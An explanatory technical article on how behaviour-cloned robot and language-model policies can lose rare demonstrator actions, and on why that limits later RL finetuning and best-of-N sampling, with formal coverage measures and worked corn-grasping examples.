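# Demonstrator action coverage in behaviour cloning and its effect on later reinforcement learning

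## What are behaviour cloning, RL finetuning and best-of-N sampling?

Behaviour cloning (BC) trains a model to act by copying recorded behaviour. A demonstrator, either a person or an existing controller, performs a task several times, and the model, called a policy, learns by supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy acts, receives a score for the outcome, and adjusts to score higher next time. Developers of robots and language models commonly clone a policy first and then improve it with RL, a step they call RL finetuning. Best-of-N sampling leaves the cloned policy unchanged, draws N candidate actions from it, and carries out the one that a scoring function rates highest.

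Both kinds of improvement depend on what the cloned policy does when it runs. If it never tries an action that the demonstrator sometimes took, that action's outcome can't be scored and the action can't be selected. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues named the property at risk "demonstrator action coverage" in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (December 2025). It means, roughly, that the cloned policy still tries everything the demonstrator would.

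### A robot arm, a piece of corn and a pot

One task from that paper can illustrate the terms. A WidowX 250, a research arm with six degrees of freedom, has to pick up a piece of corn and put it in a pot. A person steered the arm through the task by remote control ten times, and the recordings are the demonstrations.

The situation at any moment is the *state*, written $s$: where the arm, the corn and the pot are. (The controller in fact receives camera images, and as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note, an image can leave an object's mass or friction uncertain. The theory mostly ignores the gap.) An *action* $a$ is a command to the arm, such as a small movement of the gripper. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for acting, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The arm observes, acts, observes the result and acts again, for $H$ steps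 in all; $H$ is the *horizon*, and one complete run is a *rollout*. Every step brings a *reward* between 0 and 1, often 0. The rewards of a rollout add up to its *return*, and the measure of a policy is the return it earns on average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h, a_h)\Big]$$

In the corn task the only reward is a 1 for getting the corn into the pot, so $J(\pi)$ is simply the success rate.

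The demonstrator is also a policy, written $\pi^\beta$. It need not be good, or even consistent. The operator may grasp the corn by the middle on one run and by the end on the next, and one grasp may be worse than the other.

### Copying the demonstrator

Behaviour cloning is an exercise in maximum likelihood: among all the policies a model can represent, it picks the one under which the recorded actions were most probable. The simplest case has a finite list of states and actions, so that the policy is a table. Let $T(s)$ be the number of times the demonstrator visited state $s$, and $T(s,a)$ the number of those visits on which it took action $a$. Each state is then a separate problem, which is to choose probabilities that sum to one and make $\sum_a T(s,a)\log \pi(a \mid s)$ as large as possible. At the maximum the derivative $T(s,a)/\pi(a \mid s)$ has the same value for every action with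 a positive count, so the probabilities are proportional to the counts:

$$\hat\pi^{\mathrm{bc}}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} T(s,a)/T(s) & \text{if } T(s) > 0 \\ 1/A & \text{if } T(s) = 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $A$ is the number of available actions. The second line is a convention. Where the demonstrator never went, every policy fits the data equally well, and the cloned policy spreads its choice evenly. (Wagenmaker and colleagues keep a separate table for each step of the rollout, which changes nothing in the reasoning.)

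Suppose the corn lay in the same place in all ten demonstrations, and the operator grasped it by the middle seven times and by the end three times. The cloned policy grasps the middle with probability 0.7 and the end with probability 0.3. Even if the end grasp slips every time, the policy still uses it in three runs out of ten, because the formula does not include success.

A real arm's camera never records exactly the same image twice, and the arm's movements vary continuously, so a neural network has to replace the table. The most common choice in robotics is a diffusion policy. During training, the network learns to predict the random noise added to a demonstrated action. When the arm runs, the policy starts from a random vector and removes noise step by step, using the current state, until an action remains. *From Prior to Pro* (Sun and Song, 2026) describes the resulting policy as a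 map from a state and a random vector to an action, and different vectors can lead to different grasps.

### Improving the cloned policy

Policy-gradient methods change the weights of the policy, written $\theta$. The arm performs a batch of rollouts, a person or a program scores them, and the update follows an estimate of

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)\, G_h\Big]$$

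where $G_h$ is the reward collected from step $h$ onward. Each action in a rollout becomes more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a failed rollout would contribute nothing at all, so practitioners usually subtract an estimate of the reward they expected from that state. An action that turned out worse than expected then becomes less likely.

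Diffusion policies give no explicit formula for the probability of the final action, which makes policy gradients hard to apply. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (DPPO), by Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024), solves this by treating each noise-removing step as a separate decision. Each step draws from a Gaussian whose centre the network sets, and the probability of that draw is easy to calculate, so the gradient above can be applied to each step. The reward arrives only after the last step, when the arm moves. A diffusion policy may take as many as 100 steps per action, but Ren and colleagues found that finetuning the last few is often enough. DPPO performed best overall among the finetuning methods in the paper's benchmarks, although other researchers had expected policy gradients to work badly in this setting because the chain of small decisions makes the task so much longer.

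*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) presents diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL), which applies RL without changing the diffusion policy's weights. If the noise removal adds no further randomness, the starting vector fully determines the action in a given state. Normally that vector is drawn at random, but DSRL uses a second, much smaller policy to choose it based on the state. RL trains this small policy on the reward that the resulting action earns. Training treats the frozen diffusion policy as part of the environment, so almost any RL algorithm can be used. In some of the real-robot tests, success rose from 20% to 90% within 50 episodes. DSRL can reach only actions that the diffusion policy produces from some starting vector.

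Best-of-N sampling needs a way to rate an action before the arm carries it out. That rating comes from a *Q-function*:

$$Q_h^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=h}^{H} r_k(s_k,a_k) \,\Big|\, s_h = s,\ a_h = a\Big]$$

This is the expected reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and then following policy $\pi$. For a grasp in the corn task, it is the probability that the corn ends up in the pot if the arm grasps that way and then follows $\pi$. Many robotics papers multiply rewards by a factor slightly below one for each step of delay, so that a quick success counts for more than a slow one.

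To learn the Q-function, Wagenmaker and colleagues run the cloned policy on the task (100 times on the real arm), label each rollout a success or a failure, and fit a network to the recordings with implicit Q-learning, an algorithm for learning values from stored data. Then, in every state, the cloned policy proposes N actions, and the arm executes the one with the highest estimated value. If the policy chooses a good grasp three times in ten, eight independent proposals include at least one good grasp with probability $1 - 0.7^8$, or about 94%. The arm executes a good grasp only if the Q-function gives one the highest value.

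Sampling several actions and choosing among them can help when a policy fails through imprecision, because a slightly different action from the same policy might have succeeded. In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) found such errors in a widely used robot policy. It lost its grip on a toy-sized pepper it was trying to put in a pot, because the surface was slippery and the grasp point poor. It also held a piece of sushi for too long and dropped it outside the pot. The researchers sampled several actions from the policy and favoured those with high Q-values, which improved performance on their real-world tasks by 82%. They trained the Q-function on existing demonstrations instead of fresh rollouts, and added the missing rewards by marking the last three steps of each recording as a success.

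A Q-function can also learn from failures, which a cloned policy cannot safely copy. *Beyond Imitation* (Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this difference. A frozen cloned policy proposes a set of short movement sequences, the Q-function scores them, and the robot executes an average weighted towards the high scorers. This is similar to best-of-N, except that the robot blends the candidates instead of picking one. After each round of practice, only the Q-function changes. On a cup-stacking task with a real two-armed robot, success rose from 40% to 90% in five rounds, while further imitation of only the successful rollouts stalled at 55%. Developers can also combine the methods. *OGPO* (2026), a paper on finetuning diffusion-type policies, describes a version of DSRL that uses a Q-function to filter several proposals from the small steering policy.

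### Why clone first and reinforce afterwards

Cloning alone limits how well a policy can perform. The recordings show what the operator did but not how well each choice turned out, and maximum likelihood favours copying them faithfully, including the operator's bad habits. Wagenmaker and colleagues cite a theorem by Rajaraman and others that no method using only unlabelled demonstrations can guarantee a smaller shortfall against the demonstrator than the table policy does, ignoring logarithmic factors. Robots also face compounding error, which Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) describes. A small mistake by a cloned policy leaves the arm in a situation slightly unlike any in the recordings, where the policy is likely to make a bigger mistake.

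Training a real robot with RL alone is impractical. Gao and colleagues point out that real attempts use up time, equipment and energy, and often need a person to supervise or reset the scene. An untrained arm moving at random would almost never put corn in a pot, so nearly every rollout would get zero reward and the policy would learn nothing from it. Training on demonstrations first gets the policy to succeed occasionally, which gives RL some successes to reinforce.

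*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, is a clear example of the two stages. The researchers began with π0.6, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. For each of four precise tasks, they collected between one and ten hours of remote-controlled demonstrations and further trained π0.6 to imitate them. Then they froze it and trained two small networks by RL over 400 to 1,000 episodes, with a person marking each episode as a success or failure. One is a Q-function. The other edits the frozen model's proposed movement, and training penalises it for straying far from that proposal. On a task that requires driving a tiny screw, success rose from 20% to 65%.

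The same system also became faster than its demonstrators after RL. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that plugging in an Ethernet cable took the model a median of 228 control steps before RL and 66 after, compared with 146 for the human operators. Half of the final runs were faster than any demonstration. When a first attempt failed, the robot pressed and wiggled the plug until it went in, a move that does not appear in the demonstrations.

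So practice can lead a robot outside the recorded behaviour, at least close to what the cloned policy already does. Going further looks harder. When Xu and colleagues removed the penalty for straying, which left RL to search the whole space of movements, performance fell more than when they removed any other part. DSRL, which chooses only among movements the frozen model can generate, reached a similar success rate on the Ethernet task but gained much less speed.

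Laboratories vary this procedure. For π∗0.6, Physical Intelligence replaced plain imitation in the first stage with RL on stored data, then trained on demonstrations of each task, then let the robot practise. Practice more than doubled both the success rate and the number of espresso drinks made per hour, but it still started from the policy that the earlier stages had produced. Sun and Song base their own finetuning method on this dependence. They argue that the pretrained policy should already cover workable solutions, even if imprecisely, and that RL should then concentrate on the ones that succeed.

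Cloned policies are usually judged by their success rate, which doesn't directly show whether a policy meets that rule. Two policies could put the corn in the pot equally often even if one can still produce both of the operator's grasps and the other can produce only one.

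## What does it mean to cover a demonstrator's actions?

To detect whether a cloned policy has lost one of the operator's grasps, Wagenmaker and colleagues compare the two policies' probabilities directly. A policy $\pi$ achieves *demonstrator action coverage* with parameter $\gamma > 0$ if, for every state $s$, every step $h$ and every action $a$,

$$\pi_h(a \mid s) \ \ge\ \gamma \cdot \pi^\beta_h(a \mid s).$$

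In words, the policy gives each action at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the demonstrator's probability. The largest $\gamma$ that satisfies this condition is the smallest ratio $\pi_h(a \mid s)/\pi^\beta_h(a \mid s)$ among the actions the demonstrator sometimes takes. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so $\gamma$ cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if the policy copies the demonstrator exactly. Actions the demonstrator never takes impose no constraint, because the right-hand side is zero for them.

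In the ten corn demonstrations, the operator used a middle grasp seven times and an end grasp three times. Suppose the operator also sometimes grasps with the gripper tilted, but happened not to in those ten runs. The operator's long-run frequencies are 60% middle, 30% end and 10% tilted. The table compares three policies with the operator.

| Policy | Middle | End | Tilted | $\gamma$ | $1/\gamma$ |
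|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Cloned from the ten runs | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| A more cautious copy | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Random choice | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1.8 |

For the cautious copy, the three ratios are about 1.27, 0.73 and 0.2, and the smallest is $\gamma$. On average, the copy needs at most $1/\gamma = 5$ times as many draws as the operator to produce a given type of grasp. This maximum applies to the tilted grasp, which the operator produces once in 10 attempts on average and the copy once in 50. The end grasp takes only about 1.4 times as many draws. For a 90% chance of at least one tilted grasp among the candidates, best-of-N sampling needs 22 draws from the operator's distribution and 114 from the copy's. The cloned policy never produces a tilted grasp, however many draws are taken.

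The inequality also means that, in any state, a policy with parameter $\gamma$ acts as if it drew from the demonstrator's distribution with probability $\gamma$ and from some other distribution the rest of the time. Over a rollout, a particular sequence of $H$ actions may therefore be as little as $\gamma^H$ times as likely as it was under the demonstrator. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and ten steps, that is about one thousandth.

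### Entropy, states and loss

Random choice has the highest $\gamma$ of the three imitators in the table, but it would control a robot poorly. A real arm chooses among far more than three movements, and most of them are useless. If there were 1,000, random choice would still have a positive $\gamma$ of about 0.0017, but it would use one of the operator's grasps only three times in a thousand. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TMRL*, describe this as a trade-off, since random actions guarantee coverage but perform the task poorly. Coverage is therefore useful only if the policy also performs about as well as the ordinary clone.

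High entropy, meaning that a policy spreads its choices over many actions, doesn't guarantee coverage either. A policy that chose evenly among 999 movements but left out the tilted grasp would have high entropy and $\gamma = 0$. Coverage doesn't require high entropy, since if the operator always grasped the corn in the same way, a policy that always did the same would have zero entropy and $\gamma = 1$.

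Covering *states* is different from covering actions. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that in research on learning from stored data, "coverage" usually describes the quality of a dataset instead of a policy. Recordings with the corn in every corner of the table would cover the states well, but a policy trained on them could still omit the tilted grasp in each one. Action coverage also doesn't stop a policy from drifting into unfamiliar situations. With $\gamma = 0.9$ in every state, the inequality guarantees only a 0.5% chance ($0.9^{50}$) that the policy acts as the demonstrator would throughout a 50-step run. Strictly, the inequality also has to hold in the unfamiliar states, where $\pi^\beta$ stands for what the demonstrator would have done.

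Low imitation loss can be misleading. The usual loss is the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the recorded actions. On the ten recordings, the cloned policy has a loss of 0.61. The operator's true frequencies have a loss of 0.72, because they include some probability for a grasp that the recordings don't contain. The cloned policy therefore has a lower loss than the demonstrator, even though its $\gamma = 0$.

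Fresh test data would expose that error as soon as a tilted grasp appeared, but an average over fresh data can also mislead. Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to find paths through graphs. In the final stage of training, 90% of the example paths followed one rule at each fork and 10% followed the opposite rule. The correct rule depended on a feature of the graph that was too hard for the model to compute. Early on, the model learned both rules about equally well, so a few samples were enough to include the right path. Further training kept improving the average fit by making the model more likely to follow the common rule and less likely to follow the rare one. The best checkpoint for repeated sampling came from the middle of training.

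### The coverage profile

To track that loss, Chen and colleagues use a measure of their own. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a complete answer, $\pi$ the source of the training data and $\hat\pi$ the trained model. The *coverage profile* is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \mathbb{P}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

Coverage can be measured as the probability that an answer drawn from the demonstrator is at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under the demonstrator. Smaller values mean better coverage. $N$ corresponds to the number of samples one can draw from the model. An answer that has become 1,000 times rarer is unlikely to appear in 100 samples.

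If we treat a single grasp as the whole answer, both measures apply to the corn task. For the cautious copy, the tilted grasp is the only one at least twice as rare as it is for the operator, who uses it 10% of the time, so $\mathrm{Cov}_2 = 0.1$. No grasp is at least six times as rare, so $\mathrm{Cov}_6 = 0$. For the cloned policy, the profile is 0.1 for every $N$ from 2 upward. In a one-step problem like this, a policy has coverage parameter $\gamma$ exactly when its profile is zero for every $N$ above $1/\gamma$. Wagenmaker and colleagues' condition thus sets a limit for every action in every state, while the coverage profile weights each failure by how often the source would encounter it.

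Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a Bernoulli model, which has two outcomes, 0 and 1. If outcome 1 has probability $p^\star = 0.01$, then 100 examples will all be zeros with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. In that case, maximum likelihood sets the probability of a 1 to zero.

The standard measure of distance between the source and the model is the *KL divergence*, the average of $\log(\pi/\hat\pi)$ over outcomes from the source. Here one term is infinite, so the average is too. The coverage profile is the probability that the same logarithm exceeds $\log N$, so an infinite value counts the same as any other value above $\log N$. The missing outcome has probability 0.01, and the profile is 0.01 for every $N \ge 2$. The *missing mass*, the total probability of outcomes absent from the sample, is also 0.01.

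The profile stays small whatever the value of $p^\star$. Suppose we want a bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$. If the number of examples $n$ is well above $\log(1/\delta)/p^\star$, the sample almost certainly contains enough 1s for the model to give them at least half their true probability, so the model underestimates no outcome's probability by more than a factor of two. If $n$ is smaller, the model may miss outcome 1 entirely, but then $p^\star$ is at most about $\log(1/\delta)/n$, and the profile cannot exceed $p^\star$. In both cases, the profile shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. Chen and colleagues also prove, for much richer models, that coverage improves with data faster than the KL divergence does.

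Behaviour cloning is maximum likelihood, so the same model can cover its source well by one definition and fail to cover the demonstrator by another. It covers the source well because what it misses is rare, but it fails to cover the demonstrator because it gives a possible action zero probability, which makes $\gamma = 0$. Wagenmaker and colleagues regard the two papers as complementary and say that their negative result applies especially when demonstrations are few.

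Which measure matters depends on which outcomes are rewarded. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough draws, best-of-N sampling falls short of a comparison policy by at most about the coverage profile, measured against that policy. For some reward functions, the shortfall is nearly that large. If only outcome 1 earns a reward, the source earns 0.01 per attempt and the model earns nothing. This 0.01 difference understates what the model has lost. Someone who drew 100 times from the source and kept the best result would succeed 63% of the time, and the best possible policy would always succeed, but the model never earns a reward that later improvement could build on.

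Their theory allows for this by assuming that the source succeeds reasonably often. If the source answers correctly 10% of the time and the profile is $\varepsilon$ at level $N/10$, the error after best-of-N is about $10\varepsilon$. If the source succeeds 1% of the time, the multiplier is 100. In the two-outcome example, the bound becomes $100 \times 0.01 = 1$, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The multiplier cancels the small profile in this way whenever success depends on a single action and that action is the missing one. If successes are spread over many answers, losing a few of the rarest does little harm. A small coverage profile is therefore more reassuring for a question with many valid answers than for a robot task where only one rare grasp works.

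Wagenmaker and colleagues' condition can also be too strict. Their theory assumes a finite list of actions, but a gripper's position varies continuously. Suppose the operator's position follows a bell curve and the clone's bell curve is 10% narrower. In the tails, the clone's density falls towards zero relative to the operator's, so $\gamma = 0$ even though the policies are almost indistinguishable. The coverage profile at $N = 10$, by contrast, is below one in 100,000. For continuous actions, the inequality is therefore best treated as an ideal that a policy can approach over the range of movements that matter.

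### Mistakes, missing moves and new tasks

A demonstrator's rare actions may be mistakes. The inequality requires the policy to keep the tilted grasp even if it always drops the corn. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on transcripts of human chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They attribute this to low-temperature sampling, which shifts probability from rare moves to likely ones. At a temperature of one half, the operator's 10% tilted grasp would drop to about 2%, and $\gamma$ to about 0.22. Losing this coverage improves performance if rare actions are mostly errors.

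One response is to require coverage only of good actions. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define a policy's coverage as

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of answers to prompt $x$ that earn the highest reward. This is the average number of draws needed to see a best answer, and no demonstrator appears in it. If the middle grasp is best, the cloned policy needs only about 1.4 draws, and the lost tilted grasp is irrelevant. If only the tilted grasp works, the number is infinite. This is closer to what RL needs, but nobody can use it to decide which actions to keep when the demonstrations carry no rewards. Before finetuning, a rare mistake and a rare stroke of skill look the same in the recordings, which is the best argument for protecting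 both.

Suppose the demonstrator never takes the best action. The condition for that action becomes $\pi(a \mid s) \ge 0$, which is always true, so a perfect copy of the demonstrator has $\gamma = 1$ but never takes the action either. RL can sometimes find it anyway, as it did when a robot learned to wiggle an Ethernet plug, but the exploration then has to come from something other than the copied behaviour.

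The definition is hardest to apply when the task is new and no demonstrator has attempted it. Wagenmaker and colleagues took a policy trained on corn, replaced the corn with a banana, and asked the robot to pick it up. There are no banana demonstrations to cover, so $\gamma$ depends on a guess about what the operator would have done. Hong and colleagues study this situation deliberately, applying the inequality to tasks missing from the training data. They write $\kappa$ in place of $\gamma$ and let the "state" include the instruction. In one of their tests, a pretrained robot model asked to put a sausage in a pot reached for a carrot almost every time. Any competent demonstrator would have reached for the sausage, so the imagined comparison is clear enough to be useful in this case.

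Even for a familiar task, $\gamma$ and the coverage profile can't be calculated, because both depend on the source's true probabilities, which recordings don't reveal. Chen and colleagues note an exception when the source is itself a model whose probabilities can be read off. Hong and colleagues instead report success@K, the share of starting positions from which at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds. They call it a direct measurement of demonstrator action coverage, which is too strong, because a policy that has kept one reliable grasp and lost the operator's other two would score very well. Success@K measures whether a policy can reach *some* solution, which is closer to Huang and colleagues' definition.

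### Necessary in some cases, never a guarantee

Coverage is not always necessary for effective RL finetuning. Wagenmaker and colleagues call it "a minimal condition necessary for effective RL finetuning" in their abstract for ICML 2026, but write in the body of the paper that it is necessary "in some cases". Hong and colleagues call it a strict prerequisite. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that in some problems, a clone without coverage cannot be improved to the demonstrator's level using only data from running it, because the missing action is the one that earns the reward. If another action works equally well, or the training method adds its own exploration, a policy can have $\gamma = 0$ and still improve.

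Experiments on language models fit this narrower claim. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model first taught the correct derivation for a task reached about 85% accuracy under RL with a sparse reward, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%. The unmodified model almost never sampled the complete chain of reasoning, so RL had almost nothing to reinforce. It lacked coverage of a correct answer, which is the same as coverage of the demonstrator's actions only if the demonstrator gives that answer.

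Good initial coverage can disappear during training. Huang and colleagues analyse REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, on a single-prompt problem where the starting model needs at most six draws on average to produce a best answer. They use exact gradients, so there is no sampling noise. The expected reward rises throughout, but the probability of a best answer first falls to an exponentially small value and then takes exponentially many steps to recover.

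A single update shows how this can happen. In such a model each answer has a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. The gradient changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the current average. Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 0.1, a decent answer has reward 0.9 and probability 0.7, and a third answer has reward 0 and probability 0.2. The average reward is 0.73. The best answer's score rises in proportion to $0.1 \times 0.27 = 0.027$, and the decent answer's in proportion to $0.7 \times 0.17 = 0.119$. The decent answer's score rises more because the policy already produces it more often, and the best answer's probability falls even though the average reward rises.

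## Why does a cloned policy drop actions when demonstrations are few?

The simplest reason is chance. Suppose the demonstrator takes an action with probability $p$ in state $s$, and the recordings contain $n$ independent visits to that state. Each visit misses the action with probability $1-p$, so all of them miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$:

| Visits to the state | Action taken 30% of the time | Action taken 10% of the time | Action taken 1% of the time |
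|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 3% | 35% | 90% |
| 30 | under 0.01% | 4% | 74% |
| 50 | under 0.01% | 0.5% | 61% |

The corn operator uses the tilted grasp 10% of the time, so there is about a one-in-three chance that ten runs won't include it. Getting that chance below 5% takes 29 runs, or 299 for an action used 1% of the time.

Here $n$ is the number of visits to one state, which can be small even when the dataset is large. Suppose developers record 1,000 demonstrations with the corn in 100 different places, ten in each, and treat each place as a separate state. On average, the tilted grasp will be missing from 35 of the 100 places, and a single such place makes $\gamma$ zero. With 50 visits to each place, the chance that at least one place lacks the grasp is still 40%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 72 visits to each. Unusual situations are even harder to cover.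 If the operator drops the corn once in 100 runs, 1,000 demonstrations include only about ten recoveries.

### Estimating what the recordings lack

The operator uses the tilted grasp with probability 0.1, but it is absent from the ten corn runs, so their missing mass is 0.1. The average missing mass over all possible sets of ten runs is $\sum_a p_a(1-p_a)^{10}$, or about 0.043, where $p_a$ is the operator's true frequency for action $a$.

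Developers don't know those frequencies, but they can estimate the missing mass from the recordings alone. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to work by Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of actions that appear exactly once, divided by the number of recordings. An action that appears exactly once would be new to someone who had seen only the other recordings. The share of recordings with such an action therefore estimates how often the next recording would show an action not yet seen.

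Over many sets of ten runs, the estimate for the corn task averages 0.051, slightly above the true average of 0.043, but it can be badly wrong for a single small dataset. The operator's ten runs contain seven middle grasps and three end grasps, so no grasp appears exactly once and the estimate is zero, although the true missing mass is 0.1. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the missing mass is dependable for every distribution, so a dependable estimate requires some assumption about the demonstrator.

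For continuous actions, two recordings never match exactly. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) therefore counts a point as missing if it is farther than a chosen distance from every recorded point. The Good–Turing estimate is then the share of recorded points that have no neighbour within that distance. For a robot with a camera, though, the states differ as well as the actions. If every image is unique, each state is visited once and its only recorded action appears once, so the estimate is 100%. That is too high for an operator who always grasps the same way, but one visit to each state is not enough to tell whether the operator is consistent.

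### Why maximum likelihood ignores unseen actions

Training the same model for longer doesn't add the missing actions to the policy. Giving probability to an unseen action raises the training loss, as it did in the corn task (from 0.61 to 0.72), so the loss is lowest when that probability is zero.

Wagenmaker and colleagues describe the same result in Bayesian terms. They start from a *uniform prior*, which treats every possible combination of frequencies as equally plausible before any recordings are seen. After seven middle grasps and three end grasps, the plausibility of the frequencies $(p_{\text{middle}}, p_{\text{end}}, p_{\text{tilted}})$ is proportional to $p_{\text{middle}}^7\, p_{\text{end}}^3$. This is greatest at $(0.7, 0.3, 0)$, which is the cloned policy, so behaviour cloning picks the single most probable estimate of the demonstrator.

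Many other estimates are nearly as plausible. Under the same assumptions, after ten runs there is a 54% chance that the operator uses the tilted grasp more than 5% of the time, and a 28% chance that they use it more than 10% of the time. If the operator had made 100 runs, with 70 middle grasps and 30 end grasps, the chance that they use the tilted grasp more than 5% of the time would be only 0.5%. Behaviour cloning returns the same policy in both cases because it keeps only the most probable estimate and discards the uncertainty around it.

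### A good imitation on average

By the usual measure of imitation, behaviour cloning does very well. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, compared the return of the table policy with the demonstrator's. For $T$ demonstrations of $H$ steps in a task with $S$ states, they proved that

$$J(\pi^\beta) - \mathbb{E}\big[J(\hat\pi^{\mathrm{bc}})\big] \ \lesssim\ \frac{H^2 S \log T}{T},$$

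where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor and the average is over the datasets that the demonstrator might have produced. They also proved that for any method that learns without rewards, there is a task on which it falls short by at least about $H^2S/T$, up to the maximum possible loss of $H$. This second result holds even if the demonstrator always acts the same way in a given state, and even if the learner can ask what the demonstrator would do in the states it reaches. Apart from constants, the two bounds differ only by the factor $\log T$.

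The number of actions doesn't appear in either formula. Rajaraman and colleagues show in their proof that the expected shortfall comes entirely from runs that reach a state absent from the recordings. Such a run has probability at most about $SH\log T/T$ and can lose at most $H$ in reward. Multiplying these bounds gives the $H^2$ factor. In states that the recordings include, the cloned policy's errors cancel out on average.

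Suppose only the tilted grasp gets the corn into the pot, so the operator succeeds 10% of the time. If 100 laboratories each cloned this operator from their own ten runs, about 35 would get a policy that never succeeds, 39 would get one that succeeds 10% of the time, and 26 would get a better one. The average success rate would be 10%, the same as the operator's, so the expected shortfall is zero. But each laboratory has just one dataset, so its policy has a 35% chance of missing the only grasp that works.

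Behaviour cloning takes much longer to learn the probabilities of individual actions than to reach a good average return. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that even with a single state, the distance between the cloned and true action distributions can shrink as slowly as $\sqrt{A/T}$, where $A$ is the number of actions. A cloned policy can therefore achieve close to the return of the best possible imitation while still missing some actions or badly estimating their probabilities.

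The guarantee is also of little use for a typical robot dataset. With 1,000 states and 50 steps, $H^2S/T$ falls below the maximum loss $H$ only after 50,000 demonstrations, even ignoring the constant and the logarithm. Behaviour cloning often works with far fewer because real tasks are easier than the worst case and neural networks can generalise across similar states.

### Averaging and smoothness in neural networks

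Continuous actions bring problems that the table policy doesn't have. The simplest neural policy predicts one movement per state and learns by minimising the squared error. Suppose the operator grasped the corn at its middle, 0 cm, in seven recordings and at its end, 5 cm, in three. The squared error is then smallest at 1.5 cm, where the operator never grasped.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, tested this kind of policy on four simulated navigation tasks with 2 to 16 valid routes each. It averaged the routes and never succeeded. It also had a 0% success rate on a real surgical robot that had to grasp tissue in one of two ways.

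Diffusion policies can avoid this averaging, since different starting vectors can lead to different movements. Datres and colleagues found a subtler limit, which depends on how sharply the movement changes when the starting vector changes. Let $L$ be the largest change in the action per unit change in the starting vector, and let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between two strategies. The number of strategies that the policy uses with probability above $\tau$ is then at most

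$$1 + \left\lfloor c_\tau \frac{L}{\Delta} \right\rfloor,$$

where $c_\tau$ depends only on $\tau$. A very smooth policy therefore can't give much probability to many distant strategies. The bound is loose, however. For $\tau = 0.01$, $c_\tau$ is about 545, so it allows 16 strategies even when $L/\Delta$ is only 0.03. The policies in the experiments had values of 1.7 or more.

A more practical difficulty is that a continuous map can't jump from one strategy to another. Starting vectors between those that produce two valid routes can produce an invalid route in between. On the two tasks with 16 routes, the policy covered all or nearly all of them, but about half of the intermediate points tested gave invalid routes, and it succeeded only 47% and 41% of the time. On the tasks with two and four routes, the policy switched between routes much more sharply and succeeded 100% and 99% of the time.

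Some other policies represent the choice of strategy with a hidden variable, and training penalises the information about the action that this variable carries. ACT is one such policy, and Datres and colleagues expect its default penalty to leave only one strategy in most cases. Losing a strategy doesn't necessarily reduce success. One policy in the tissue experiment collapsed to a single way of grasping and still succeeded 85% of the time.

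### One recorded action per image

Even a policy that can represent several strategies may not learn them from standard robot data. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* that each recorded observation normally comes with only one action, because the robot never returns to exactly the same observation. In the earlier table's terms, every state has $n = 1$.

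Suppose the corn was in a slightly different place in each of the ten runs. A policy that chose the middle grasp with probability 0.7 everywhere would have a loss of 0.61, while one that memorised which grasp went with which place would have a loss of zero. Maximum likelihood therefore favours memorising, even though the operator was choosing at random. Diffusion policies have the same problem. Chew Chia and colleagues cite a proof that a policy that exactly minimises the usual training objective generates only the actions recorded for each training observation. Whether real networks get close to that minimum is an empirical question.

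In the paper's controlled test, each observation is a list of 16 numbers, only one of which matters. A valid action falls in one of four intervals, which the demonstrator uses equally often. The researchers first trained a diffusion policy on 1,000 different observations with one action each. At a training observation, the policy's valid actions all came from the interval containing the recorded action, and drawing 100 actions instead of 10 barely increased the number of intervals it reached. When they trained the same network on the same amount of data, but with 10 observations and 100 actions each, it used all four intervals evenly. The first policy therefore dropped actions because its training data had only one action per observation.

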